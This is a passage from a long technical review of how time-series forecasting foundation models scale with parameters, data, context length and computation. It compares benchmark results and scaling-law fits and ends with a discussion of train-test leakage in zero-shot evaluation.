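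The short context may have mattered too. In their study of 21 models, Dai, Liu and colleagues found that model size helps most with long histories, and 336 hourly readings cover only two weeks.

Two parts of the finding survive these objections. Enlarging a model without adding data is wasteful and can make it worse, which matters to anyone training on a company's own records. And a pre-trained model fine-tuned for one dataset can lose most of its layers without getting worse. A lack of pre-training data can't explain this second result, because Sundial trained on about a trillion observations, or more than 2,000 per parameter, and still performed as well without 73% of its layers. But Qiu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on its new dataset. They did not test whether a pruned Sundial can still forecast hundreds of unfamiliar series without fine-tuning, where the extra layers would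 be most likely to help.

### Larger models in the same family do better, but slowly

The paradox mostly disappears on a broader set of tests. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the GIFT-Eval scores of many model families in *Reverso*. The table shows the families with several sizes from one generation, with MASE relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The last column gives the average improvement per doubling in size.

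| Family | Smallest | Largest | MASE, smallest | MASE, largest | Cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xihe | 9.5 million | 1.5 billion | 0.766 | 0.711 | 1.0% |
| YingLong | 6 million | 300 million | 0.880 | 0.798 | 1.7% |
| Moirai 1.0 | 14 million | 311 million | 0.946 | 0.875 | 1.7% |
| Kairos | 10 million | 50 million | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.6% |
| Reverso | 0.2 million | 2.6 million | 0.757 | 0.706 | 1.9% |

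The largest model is the best in every family, including Moirai, whose large version looked worse than the small one on most of the six datasets that Qiu and colleagues cite. Four of those six are readings from electrical transformers, all from the same collection, so they are weak evidence about forecasting in general.

The gains from making time-series models larger are small, though. Xihe improved by about 1.5% per doubling of parameters up to 94 million, and by only 0.6% per doubling after that. Kaplan and colleagues' language models improved by about 5% per doubling.

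Whether a 1% improvement is small depends on how much of the error is noise. Suppose a perfect forecaster would have a MASE of 0.65 on GIFT-Eval. Growing Xihe from 94 million parameters to 1.5 billion cuts its MASE from 0.729 to 0.711, which is 2.5% of the total error but would be 23% of the error that could still be removed. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error, so this is a reason not to dismiss small gains. It doesn't strengthen the case for larger models over other improvements, because noise makes the gains from those look smaller too.

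### What the same effort buys elsewhere

The fairest comparison changes one thing at a time in a single model. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* with PatchTST-FM, a deliberately plain transformer from IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. It has 260 million parameters and a context of up to 8,192 steps. Unlike GPT, it has no causal mask and learns by filling in hidden stretches of a series.

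Its training data has three parts: a public collection of 230 billion real observations, 10 million artificial series made by combining random waves and trends, and millions of series made by averaging real ones together. Wen and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on different mixtures:

| Training data | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial series only | 0.832 | 0.584 |
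| Real series only | 0.790 | 0.542 |
| Real, artificial and averaged series | 0.712 | 0.483 |

A network trained without any real measurements had a CRPS 42% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. This strongly supports the idea that series from different fields share basic shapes, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that a general model learns nothing that transfers. Adding artificial and averaged series to the real training data cut the CRPS by 11%, with no change to the network.

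Wen and colleagues also trained a 33-million-parameter transformer on the full mixture, and its CRPS was 0.509. The 260-million-parameter model's CRPS was 5% lower. Making the model almost eight times larger therefore reduced CRPS about half as much as improving the data did.

A longer history had a similar effect to the extra parameters. Raising the context from 2,048 to 8,192 steps lowered the CRPS from 0.500 to 0.480, or 4%, and nearly all of that came from the last doubling. The benefit was largest for series with long cycles. With a short window, the model could not tell whether a rise was part of a cycle or a lasting trend. (These runs used a training mixture that overlaps with some of the test data, so they are comparable with each other but not with the table.)

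Each of these results comes from a single training run, and Wen and colleagues don't conclude that size is unimportant. Error fell steadily as they made the network wider or deeper, and it was still falling at 260 million parameters and at the end of training. At a given number of parameters, deep and narrow networks beat shallow and wide ones, which counts against the idea that only a few layers matter. The data may again explain the difference, since their network had nearly 900 real observations per parameter, plus artificial ones.

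Covariates can improve accuracy more than either change, but only where suitable ones exist. On fev-bench, t0-alpha gained 6.3 points from covariates known in advance, and *t0* reports a gain of 2.7 points from covariates known only for the past. t0-beta, the successor to t0-alpha, has 2.5 times as many parameters and scored 4.5 points higher across all 100 tasks. A shop that already has a promotion calendar could improve its forecasts more cheaply by giving the model that calendar than by switching to a larger model.

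### How small a good model can be

Salesforce reached a similar conclusion by shrinking its own model. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the earlier design, which used several patch sizes and a mixture of distributions, with a plain decoder-only network that predicts quantiles. The team trained it on 36 million series with about 295 billion observations. The new model has 11 million parameters, compared with 311 million for the large version of Moirai 1.0, and is twice as fast. It also has a lower error on GIFT-Eval, with a MASE of 0.728 compared with 0.875.

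When Liu, Aksu and colleagues trained larger versions of Moirai 2.0, accuracy levelled off. They suggest that the data would have to grow along with the model. But their corpus would already give a model of 300 million parameters almost 1,000 observations per parameter, far more than Qiu and colleagues' models had. This plateau is therefore better evidence for the moderate view than the rising errors are.

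Fu and colleagues trained even smaller models, called Reverso, with 200,000, 550,000 and 2.6 million parameters. The largest took 40 hours to train on one H100 chip, and its MASE of 0.706 is slightly better than that of Xihe's 1.5-billion-parameter version. The lead is not meaningful, because four training runs with different random seeds averaged 0.7115, but the largest Reverso still roughly matches a model nearly 600 times its size.

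Most of Reverso's design aims to fit a long history into a small network. The model takes four versions of the series as input, side by side. One contains the latest 2,048 values, and the others reach further back by keeping only every second, fourth or eighth value, so together they cover 16,384 steps. The layers alternate between long convolutions, which take weighted sums over the whole window, and a recurrent layer, which updates a running memory at each step. In a shorter training run with networks of this size, the combination beat attention, with a MASE of 0.725 against 0.750.

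Some of Reverso's accuracy comes from processing outside the network. If a cycle is too long for the window, Reverso downsamples the series until at least eight cycles fit, which lowered the MASE from 0.719 to 0.706. It also forecasts each series twice, once with the series flipped upside down, and averages the two forecasts. Synthetic data was important, as it was for PatchTST-FM. Leaving it out raised the error from 0.738 to 0.786 in the shorter runs.

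Reverso trails larger models on short series and short horizons, handles one series at a time, and was built to give a single forecast without a range. Fu and colleagues later added a quantile output and got a CRPS of 0.499, compared with 0.489 for TiRex, a recurrent model with about 30 million parameters.

### The leading models of 2026

By autumn 2026, the best general models outperformed Reverso, but few of them were very large. The table gives their GIFT-Eval scores, mostly from the comparison in *t0*, with Reverso and Moirai 2.0 for reference.

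| Model | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral | 209 million | below 0.456 | below 0.667 |
| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 0.667 |
| Granite PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 |
| Toto 2.0, largest | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 million | 0.478 | 0.697 |
| Reverso | 2.6 million | 0.499 | 0.706 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 11.4 million | 0.516 | 0.728 |

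The newest of these is Timestral, which the French company Mistral released on 15 October. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) ranks it first among pre-trained models on GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, ahead of TimesFM-3. The limits in the table follow from that ranking.

The largest model in the table comes fifth. TiRex-2 is within half a percent of it on CRPS with a thirtieth of the parameters. Models from different families differ in almost everything besides size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of parameter count.

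The models differ most in their training data. Google has Wikipedia page views and search volumes, and Datadog has server metrics from its own business. For t0-alpha, the predecessor of t0-beta, only about one in ten training series came directly from the collection of real data, and the rest were artificial or mixtures of real series. Many developers do not release the artificial series they generate, so outsiders cannot retrain a rival model on the same data. Maximum context lengths also vary, from 512 to 16,384 steps among the slightly older models that Wen and colleagues list.

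Covariates, such as prices or weather forecasts, further complicate the comparison. The ability to use them earns a model little or no credit on GIFT-Eval, but on fev-bench it can raise a model's ranking whatever its size. TiRex-2 uses different trained weights for each of the two benchmarks.

The PatchTST-FM models show how these factors get mixed up. IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card* describes the release that was among the top five on GIFT-Eval in March 2026, which has about 260 million parameters. The later release has 385 million, and its CRPS is about 3% lower than the 0.483 that Wen and colleagues reported for their model. In their experiments, each doubling in size lowered the CRPS by roughly 1.7%, so the additional parameters would lower it by only about 1%. By this rough estimate, most of the improvement came from something other than size.

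Small gaps in the table may not mean much. Wen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the GIFT-Eval tasks to see how much the scores depend on the choice of datasets. The ratio of their model's CRPS to that of Amazon's Chronos-2 was 0.995, with a 95% interval from 0.965 to 1.022. If the same margin applies to the newer models, the benchmark can't reliably separate second place from sixth. Nearly every model they examined came first on some tasks and near the bottom on others.

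A comparison within Timestral avoids most of these problems, because its four sizes share one architecture and training recipe. Mistral reports that the larger versions forecast better, but the 123-million-parameter version comes within 0.2% of the 209-million-parameter one. The 28-million-parameter version beats Chronos-2, which is four times larger, on GIFT-Eval and TIME. On an ordinary server processor, a one-day forecast takes 10 milliseconds with the smallest version and 140 with the largest. For someone forecasting millions of series every night, that difference in speed could easily matter more than a fraction of a percent in accuracy.

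### Whether a language model's own weights help

Around 2023, several groups built forecasters on the idea that parameters already trained on text might help more than simply adding parameters. They turned patches of a series into vectors, passed them through a mostly frozen GPT-2 or LLaMA, and trained a small output layer to produce the forecast.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan and colleagues (2024) took three forecasters built on language models and either removed the language model or replaced it with a single attention layer. Accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Starting from weights trained on text was no better than starting from random ones, even when there was little training data.

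Qiu and colleagues' results mostly agree. Time-LLM, one of the best-known forecasters of this type, got worse on four of six datasets when the much larger LLaMA replaced the GPT-2 its developers had used. The three GPT-2 forecasters that Qiu and colleagues examined most closely were less accurate with the full language model than with a pruned one. If knowledge of text were helping, one would expect the larger and unpruned models to forecast better.

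However, Qiu and colleagues also found that on the eight unseen datasets, the family built on language models had lower errors than the family trained from scratch, by 4% at the small size and 14% at the large one. It was also the only family that improved with size when trained on many datasets. This could mean that patterns learned from text carry over to numbers. But most of each language model was frozen, which also prevents it from memorising a small training set, and memorisation was probably the main problem for the models trained from scratch. The language models also received a written description of each dataset, and the step from GPT-2 to Qwen-3 changed the architecture and the number of trainable parameters as well as the size. Qiu and colleagues did not test the same networks frozen with random weights, which would have separated these explanations.

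None of the 2026 leaders above relies on a language model's weights. Claude and Gemini did well on WhatIf-Bench because they were used differently, in a way that let them reason in words about what a new event would do. The older forecasters used the language model only as a stack of layers between two numerical layers, which left most of what it had learned unused.

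## Whether error falls predictably with size, data and computation

Leaderboards can't isolate the effect of size, but since 2024 a few research groups have trained models in the same way at several sizes. In their results, error falls as the models get larger. It is harder to determine how steeply it falls and whether the trend could predict the next model's error.

### The first power laws

Edwards and colleagues published the first curves of this kind in 2024. They trained decoder-only transformers with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters on about 8 billion readings from 38 sources. Simulated energy use in American buildings made up 31% of the readings, audio recordings made up 24%, and most of the rest came from climate records and road traffic. The models took in one reading at a time and predicted a distribution for the next, with a context of 256 readings.

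Before comparing sizes, they looked for the best learning rate at each size. The best rate fell as the models grew, and with a badly chosen rate a large model could lose to a smaller one. They therefore fitted a formula for the rate and used it throughout. (The experiments behind the scaling paradox used one rate for every size.)

They then fitted power laws with no floor on the error, the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' first formula for text. The table gives the exponents, with the reduction in error per doubling in brackets.

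| What grows | Squared error | CRPS | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.042 (2.9%) | 0.036 (2.5%) | 0.151 (9.9%) |
| Training data | 0.062 (4.2%) | 0.027 (1.9%) | 0.188 (12.2%) |
| Computation | 0.031 (2.1%) | 0.028 (1.9%) | 0.101 (6.8%) |

On these figures, lowering the squared error by 10% takes 12 times as many parameters, five or six times as much data, or 30 times as much computation.

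The exponents in the last column are partly arbitrary, although they look much more impressive than the others. The log-likelihood loss for continuous values can be negative, and a power law can't fit negative values, so Edwards and colleagues added 2 to every loss before fitting. They point out that the constant affects the slope. In their fit, growing the model from one million to 100 million parameters lowers the shifted loss from 0.56 to 0.28, which gives an exponent of 0.15. If they had added 3 instead, the loss would fall from 1.56 to 1.28, and the exponent would be about 0.04.

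The curves for squared error and CRPS also have a mild break. The smallest models and the runs with the least computation follow a different slope from the rest. Edwards and colleagues fitted only the part after the break, since that is the part anyone would extrapolate. This is reasonable, but it means the clean power law covers less than the full five orders of magnitude in model size.

Error fell predictably with more data only when the mix of sources stayed fixed, for example when the same share was cut from every long series. Other ways of shrinking the corpus gave no clear curve. The variety of the data evidently matters as well as the amount, and a count of readings doesn't measure variety.

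The study's main weakness is that it tested the models only on series from the same sources as the training data and scored them only on the next reading. Repeating the last value is often close to the best possible one-step forecast, as in the earlier autoregressive example, so a large model may have little room to improve. Edwards and colleagues show a few examples in which larger models also produced better long forecasts, but they did not fit a curve to those.

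### How much history the data can support

All of those models had the same short context. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examines how long the context should be and explains why a longer history can make forecasts worse. Its results come from small networks trained on one dataset at a time, not from foundation models.

Their theory splits the avoidable part of the error in two. A short context leaves out information, and this part shrinks as the context grows. The other part comes from estimating the model from limited data. Suppose the model divides all possible contexts into N regions and fits a straight-line rule in each. If d is the number of independent features in a context and D is the number of training samples, the estimation error is roughly

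(N × d / D) × noise variance

With 100 regions, 20 features and 100,000 samples, the estimation error is 2% of the noise variance. Doubling the length of the context roughly doubles d, which raises the error to 4%. Beyond some length, the added estimation error outweighs the added information. More training data increases that length by an amount that depends on α, the rate at which the importance of successive features declines. The best d is proportional to (D/N)^(1/α). If α is 1.5, eight times as much data makes the best d four times as large.

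Experiments on eight standard datasets mostly supported this. The best context length increased as Shi and colleagues used more of the training data. It also varied widely between datasets. A linear model predicting daily exchange rates did best with fewer than 30 days of history, even when trained on the whole training set. On hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the linear model did best with more than 300 hours of history, even when trained on only 11% of the training set.

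They also found that error fell with data and network width as a power law plus a floor, the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used for text. The exception was a convolutional network trained on 15-minute transformer readings, which got worse as it grew because it overfitted. In this setting, a bigger model with the same data also needs a shorter context, because the fraction increases with model size (N) and decreases with the amount of data (D).

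### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Yao and colleagues returned to large mixed corpora and asked whether the curves hold out of distribution, meaning on datasets not in the training corpus. They trained on 17 billion readings from 39 datasets, keeping only series whose signal was at least 100 times as strong as their noise. Their models ranged from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters, and the test datasets included electricity use, weather and a large part of the Monash archive.

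Log-likelihood loss was higher on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, but the gap stayed roughly constant as model size changed, so improvements on one carried over to the other. Kaplan and colleagues saw the same pattern in text. This is encouraging for transfer, although the training corpus also contained energy and climate data, so the new datasets mostly came from fields already represented in training. On unfamiliar data, the models needed at least 3 million parameters to beat exponential smoothing, which takes almost no computation to fit.

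The results for data quantity are less consistent. Yao and colleagues estimate that doubling the corpus lowers the percentage error to about 90% of its previous value on unfamiliar datasets and 97% on familiar ones. But log-likelihood loss improved more on familiar data. Percentage error divides each miss by the actual value, so a forecast of 3 when the outcome is 1 counts as 200%, and a few readings near zero can dominate the average. Yao and colleagues also ran this test with billion-parameter models on subsets as small as 10 million readings, where overfitting must account for some of the error.

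From the ratio of the exponents for size and data, they infer that data should grow as N^0.8, or about 1.7 times for each doubling of model size. Kaplan and colleagues' exponents for text have the same ratio, which Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected. The ratio for time series is no more reliable, since the same calculation on Edwards and colleagues' exponents gives 1.6 times as much data per doubling with squared error and 2.5 times with CRPS.

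Error can also fall smoothly on average while performance on individual datasets jumps. On daily births in the United States, models with 10,000 and one million parameters missed the repeating pattern, but models with 10 million and 100 million reproduced it. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have had no reason to expect this. Yao and colleagues saw similar jumps on two other datasets and compare them to the abilities that appear suddenly in large language models. One of the two, Australian electricity demand, is also on their list of training datasets, so it is a poor example of a jump on unseen data.

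Yao and colleagues trained every model size in both a decoder-only and an encoder-only version. In the encoder-only version, every patch attends to every other patch, and blank tokens mark the period to be forecast. The two versions scaled almost identically on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, the encoder-only models had a lower loss and improved slightly more with size. Loss therefore falls with size even without the GPT-style causal mask.

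### Tuning one small model for five sizes

By 2025 there was evidence that error fell predictably as models grew to about 100 million parameters, but above that size, larger releases sometimes did worse than smaller ones. Khwaja and colleagues at Datadog suspected that tuning was part of the problem. A large model takes days to train, so developers can't try hundreds of settings on it, and settings that suit a small model may be wrong for a large one.

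The learning rate is the clearest example. Each neuron sums weighted inputs from the previous layer, so widening that layer from 256 to 2,048 neurons gives it eight times as many terms to add. A training step changes all those weights, and the effects on the neuron's output tend to add up. If each weight changes by the same amount in both networks, the output moves eight times as far in the wide one, so a learning rate that worked well in the narrow network can make the wide one unstable.

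Khwaja and colleagues corrected for this with a method called u-μP, short for unit-scaled maximal update parametrization. It writes each hidden weight matrix as a fixed multiplier times a matrix of trainable numbers:

W = A × w

The entries of w start with a standard deviation of 1 at every width. The multiplier A and the size of each update to w both shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width. When the width grows eightfold, both shrink by a factor of √8, so the actual weights in W move one-eighth as far per step. With eight times as many inputs, the neuron's output moves about as far as it did in the narrow network. The best learning rate therefore stays the same, so developers can look for it on a small model.

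Their small model had 10 million parameters, and a trial run took a few hours. They searched in four rounds, choosing first the architecture details, then the training data mix, then the optimiser's settings, and finally how the learning rate should fall at the end of training. They judged each trial on GIFT-Eval's validation data and copied the winning configuration to models of 4 million, 22 million, 313 million, 1 billion and 2.5 billion parameters.

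A single training recipe may not suit models of every size. The method makes the best learning rate independent of width, but the models also differ in depth, from 4 layers to 48, and Khwaja and colleagues note that the best weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero) may not transfer. The best data mix may not transfer either. The search at 10 million parameters chose 42.5% server metrics, 57.5% artificial series and no public datasets, but the group later fine-tuned the largest model on a mix with 45% public data. If large models benefit from variety that makes small ones worse, using the mix chosen at 10 million parameters would make the large models less accurate than they could be and flatten the scaling curve.

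### What the five sizes scored

The table gives results on BOOM, Datadog's benchmark, and on GIFT-Eval. The ranks are average positions among the models in each comparison. The raw scores, which *t0* lists for the four larger sizes, are relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Lower is better in every column.

| Parameters | Training readings | BOOM, CRPS rank | GIFT-Eval, CRPS rank | GIFT-Eval, CRPS | GIFT-Eval, MASE |
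|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.40 trillion | 7.17 | – | – | – |
| 22 million | 3.40 trillion | 5.53 | 26.8 | 0.4963 | 0.7188 |
| 313 million | 5.04 trillion | 4.26 | 21.4 | 0.4814 | 0.7028 |
| 1.04 billion | 5.04 trillion | 3.96 | 21.1 | 0.4784 | 0.6992 |
| 2.45 billion | 5.04 trillion | 3.88 | 20.3 | 0.4759 | 0.6956 |

Each increase in model size improves every measure in the table. No earlier family showed this across such a wide range of sizes, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasting models inevitably get worse as they grow. However, the ranks exaggerate the gains. From 22 million to 2.45 billion parameters, a 112-fold increase, the average rank improves by more than six places, while CRPS falls by 4.1% and MASE by 3.2%, or about 0.6% and 0.5% per doubling.

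Nearly three-quarters of the improvement in CRPS comes between 22 million and 313 million parameters, but training length also changes between those sizes. The two smallest models trained for 400,000 steps and the others for 600,500, so the larger ones processed 48% more readings. Khwaja and colleagues report that they stopped the small models early because those models had converged. If so, further training would have changed little, but comparing only the three largest models is still cleaner. Among those, CRPS falls by about 0.4% each time the parameter count doubles.

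On TIME, the benchmark of fresh datasets, accuracy only partly follows model size. The largest model has the best CRPS, at 0.532, and the best average ranks. But the 313-million-parameter model has the best MASE, and it beats the one-billion-parameter model on both average ranks. Khwaja and colleagues call this a minor inversion, which is fair given how close the scores are. Still, the gap between neighbouring sizes is small enough for a change of test data to reverse it.

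Khwaja and colleagues fitted no formula for predicting a large model's score from those of smaller ones, but the GIFT-Eval scores allow a rough check. A plain power law fitted to the CRPS of the three smaller models in the table predicts 0.473 for the largest, and a formula with a floor, fitted to the same scores, predicts 0.477. The actual score was 0.476. Both predictions are within 0.6%, but the last step up in size improved the score by only 0.5%. The plain power law predicted about twice that gain and the formula with a floor a little over half of it, so they give quite different estimates of the benefit of paying for the larger model.

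### One formula for 21 released models

Dai, Liu and colleagues took another approach in October 2026. They trained no new family. Instead, they ran 21 published models, including all five sizes of Toto 2.0, on 23 forecasting tasks from GIFT-Eval, and varied how much history each model received and how far ahead it had to forecast. After averaging over tasks, they had 1,070 data points, to which they fitted a formula with five constants:

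log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N log L + 0.0222 (log L)²

R is the model's MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, H is the horizon in steps, L is the length of the history in steps, and N is the number of parameters, in millions, that the model uses for a given forecast. The logarithms are natural.

The horizon term raises the error, relative to the baseline, by about 3% for each doubling of the horizon. The two terms with L alone describe the benefit of history, which is large at first and then fades. Size appears only in the fourth term, multiplied by log L, so a larger model gains more from a longer history. This is plausible because a long history can contain patterns that only a larger model can use.

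With a history of 4,096 steps, log L is 8.32, so the exponent for size is 0.00185 × 8.32, or 0.0154. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the relative error by 2^−0.0154, or 0.989, a reduction of about 1.1%. Toto's largest model has 593 times as many parameters as its smallest, which lowers the error by about 9%. With only 512 steps of history, the same increase lowers it by 7%.

The next table shows the values of R that the formula gives for a horizon of 96 steps.

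| Parameters | 512 steps of history | 4,096 steps | 8,192 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.779 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| 313 million | 0.741 | 0.669 | 0.675 |
| 2.5 billion | 0.724 | 0.648 | 0.652 |

For the 313-million-parameter model, using eight times as much history cuts the error by about 10%, slightly more than making a model almost 600 times larger does at 4,096 steps. Someone with a long record and a small model would therefore do better to use more of the record before trying a larger model.

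The last column is slightly worse than the one before it because the squared term eventually outweighs the others. The turning point is at

L* = exp((0.362 + 0.00185 log N) / (2 × 0.0222))

With the unrounded constants, this comes to about 3,700 steps for the 4-million-parameter model and 4,800 for the 2.5-billion-parameter one. Dai, Liu and colleagues treat it as an approximate region where extra history stops helping. They checked it on eight models and 12 tasks, with full histories at every length. Increasing the history from 1,024 steps to 2,048 cut the error by 3.5%, doubling it again cut the error by 1.3%, and histories longer than 4,096 steps raised the error slightly.

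This turning point may be due more to current models than to the data. Only nine of the 21 models accept 8,192 steps. PatchTST-FM improved when given 8,192 steps instead of 4,096, so at least one network could learn to use the extra history.

The formula also appears to contradict Shi and colleagues, who found that a larger model needed a shorter context. The results differ because their networks had to learn everything from one small dataset, so a larger network had more weights to estimate from the same data. A pre-trained model has already learned its weights from billions or trillions of other readings and doesn't have to estimate them from the series it is forecasting.

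### An error of 10% and an effect of 9%

The formula's predictions are off by 10.1% on average for individual data points. Going from 4 million parameters to 2.5 billion has a total effect of 9%. For a given history and horizon, the formula's typical error is therefore as large as the effect of that increase in model size.

When Dai, Liu and colleagues drop the size term and refit the rest, the average miss becomes 9.96%, marginally better than with size included. On 111 further results from the public leaderboard, including size helps slightly, reducing the miss from 13.0% to 12.8%. A model's parameter count is therefore almost no help in predicting its score if the history and the horizon are already known.

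Size probably does have an effect, but it is small compared with that of everything else that differs between models. When they resampled the datasets 1,000 times and repeated the fit, 95% of the estimates for the size coefficient fell between 0.0009 and 0.0032. At 4,096 steps, this corresponds to a gain of 0.5% to 1.8% per doubling.

The study's best evidence for predictability comes from a test on Toto 2.0. Dai, Liu and colleagues removed all five Toto models, fitted the formula to the other 16 and predicted Toto's scores. This left only three families with more than one model size from which to estimate the size term, and their largest model has 311 million parameters. The predicted curves for Toto, whose largest model has 2.5 billion, were off by an average of 1.1% with 2,048 steps of history and 1.5% with 4,096.

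These figures are so much smaller than 10% because, for each size, Dai, Liu and colleagues averaged the error over five horizons, from 48 steps to 720, before comparing it with the prediction. If the formula is 10% too low at one horizon and 10% too high at another, the two misses nearly cancel. Without this averaging, the predictions for Toto were off by 11.5%. The formula can easily be wrong at each horizon even when it is right on average, because it has a single term for the horizon, shared by all models and histories.

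The fit is also less demanding than it sounds, because much of its success consists of getting the overall level right. If Toto's errors follow the slope in the formula, a flat line at the right height would miss the errors at the five sizes by only about 3% on average. Getting within 1.5% is clearly better, so the other families did supply useful information about the slope.

Error seems to fall more slowly with model size on the full GIFT-Eval benchmark. Between 22 million and 2.45 billion parameters, the formula with 4,096 steps of history implies a 7% fall in MASE, while Toto's scores on all 97 tasks fell by 3.2%. The 23 tasks in the study all have more than 1,000 past readings, while GIFT-Eval includes many short monthly, quarterly and yearly series. If size helps mainly when the history is long, a benchmark with many short series will show a smaller improvement.

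### Why the exponents don't line up with those for text

Comparing these exponents directly with the ones for language is misleading, because it suggests that time series models scale several times more slowly. The next table lists both sets to show why that conclusion doesn't follow.

| Study | What the error measures | Floor removed? | Exponent for size | Cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
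| Kaplan and colleagues | nats per token of text | No | 0.076 | 5% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | nats per token of text | Yes | 0.34 | 21% of the removable part |
| Edwards and colleagues | squared error, next reading | No | 0.042 | 2.9% |
| Toto 2.0 on GIFT-Eval, from 22 million parameters | CRPS relative to seasonal naive | No | 0.009 | 0.6% |
| Dai, Liu and colleagues, 4,096 steps | MASE relative to seasonal naive | No | 0.015 | 1.1% |

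The units differ. If the typical size of an error falls by 1%, its square falls by about 2%, so an exponent for squared error is twice the exponent for its square root. Edwards and colleagues' exponent of 0.042 would become 0.021 on a scale closer to that of MASE. A loss in nats has no fixed conversion to an error in customers or megawatts.

The floor, meaning the loss that no model could avoid, matters more. Even for text, the exponent rises from 0.076 to 0.34 once Hoffmann and colleagues subtract it, though they also changed the training schedule and how they counted parameters. In a forecasting ratio such as R, an unknown amount of noise stays in the numerator. Doubling the size of the 313-million-parameter model in the earlier table lowers R from 0.669 to 0.662, which is compatible with either healthy or very weak scaling. It removes 10% of the avoidable error if a perfect forecaster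 would score 0.60, much as in Henighan and colleagues' image models, but less than 3% if a perfect forecaster would score 0.40.

The models in a pooled fit also come from different developers. Dai, Liu and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by estimating the effect of size within families, then took the median across families. But Moirai, Chronos and Toto differ in their training data and in how well their developers tuned the larger versions, so the resulting slope still depends on which models companies happened to release. Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of enlarging one model while keeping everything else the same. For time series, only Toto 2.0 comes close to that above 100 million parameters. No equivalent exists at that scale for data or computation, because nobody has yet published a set of billion-parameter forecasters that differ only in how many trillions of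 readings they trained on.

Testing on series without noise avoids the problem of the unknown floor. Khwaja and colleagues did this informally with sums of three waves, with periods of 500, 100 and 20 steps, which the right formula could continue perfectly. They had each Toto model forecast up to 8,192 steps, twice the length of its training windows. The 4-million-parameter model soon produced flat or noisy lines. The 22-million model's forecasts had degraded by 4,096 steps, and the 313-million model's held until about that point. The two largest models continued the pattern to the end. The 2.5-billion model was the more accurate of the two, though it lost some detail that a well-fitted seasonal model would have kept. The differences between sizes are far more obvious here than on GIFT-Eval, as one would expect if noise hides most of them there. But the test used only one kind of artificial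 signal, and real demand or server traffic seldom repeats so exactly.

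## Whether zero-shot accuracy is transfer or familiar test data

A frozen model's benchmark score is evidence of transfer only if the model was not pre-trained on the test data or on something closely tied to it. Researchers call such overlap leakage. It is usually accidental, and in time series it takes forms that have no close parallel in text.

### How a model can already know the answers

In the simplest case, the same dataset is in both the training corpus and the test, and a large enough model partly remembers it.

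A model can also learn about an event from a different series. Suppose two neighbouring regions go through the same heat wave. A developer trains a model on region A's electricity load for that summer and holds out region B's for testing. The table gives the load in megawatts.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, in the training data | 50 | 50 | 65 | 70 | 50 |
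| Region B, in the test | 200 | 200 | 260 | 280 | 200 |

The model has to forecast days 4 and 5 for region B. After normalisation, the first three days look the same in both regions, so a model that has memorised region A's data forecasts 280 and 200 and makes no error. A model trained only on heat waves from earlier summers might forecast 270 and 260, missing by 10 and 60. The first model scores better only because its training data included the end of this heat wave. Nobody knew on day 3 that the heat would break two days later, and having memorised this heat wave will not help the model much with the next one.

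Training on data from after the test period can leak information even when the training and test data share no single event. For example, a model might be trained on recent electricity data, in which rooftop solar panels have cut midday demand, and tested on the years when the panels were just starting to spread. Its training data would include many examples of how that change continued, which forecasters at the time did not have.

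These overlaps are harder to detect than copied text. A developer can search a text corpus for sentences from the test, but people routinely rescale time series, fill their gaps and change their sampling interval, so a similar search can miss a copied series. Qiao and colleagues add that a person can't recognise a series by reading it, and that inconsistent names hide where a dataset came from. In the heat wave example, a search would find nothing because the training data contains no readings from region B.

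### Tracing 401 datasets

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced which datasets the developers of 22 published models had used for training and which for testing. Australian electricity demand, for example, is pre-training data for Timer but a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6%, or about 24, had never been in any model's pre-training or fine-tuning data, so only those could support a fair zero-shot comparison of all 22.

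Dataset names were little help in finding overlap between training and test data. One electricity dataset is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Two collections each contain a ride-sharing dataset with the same name, year and cited source, but one holds Uber data and the other Lyft data. Chronos trained on solar power data from every US state at 5-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama part of that data at intervals from 10 minutes to a week. TiRex and Toto dropped the solar dataset from their training data as a precaution because of this overlap.

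Meyer and colleagues also count it as leakage when a model trains on hourly data and is tested on daily data from the same source. Several developers, including the TimesFM and TiRex teams, treat the two datasets as practically independent. The stricter rule seems right, because a model that can recognise a trend at one interval should recognise it at another.

### How much leakage changes a score

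The best evidence on copied data comes from GIFT-Eval, which retrains Moirai on a corpus that doesn't overlap with the benchmark's test data and compares this version with the original. The original's training data included 0.1% of the test data. Meyer and colleagues list both versions' percentage errors on four traffic datasets, and the table averages these errors over datasets and horizons. Their list repeats one block of values under two datasets, so the averages count that block only once.

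| Moirai version | Error with leakage | Error without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 94% | 99% |
| Base | 79% | 93% |
| Large | 74% | 106% |

With leakage, the error falls steadily as the model grows, but without it the largest of the three models has the highest error. Leakage can therefore create the appearance of both scaling and transfer, because a larger model memorizes more. The versions with and without leakage were trained on different corpora, so the leaked data may not account for the whole gap.

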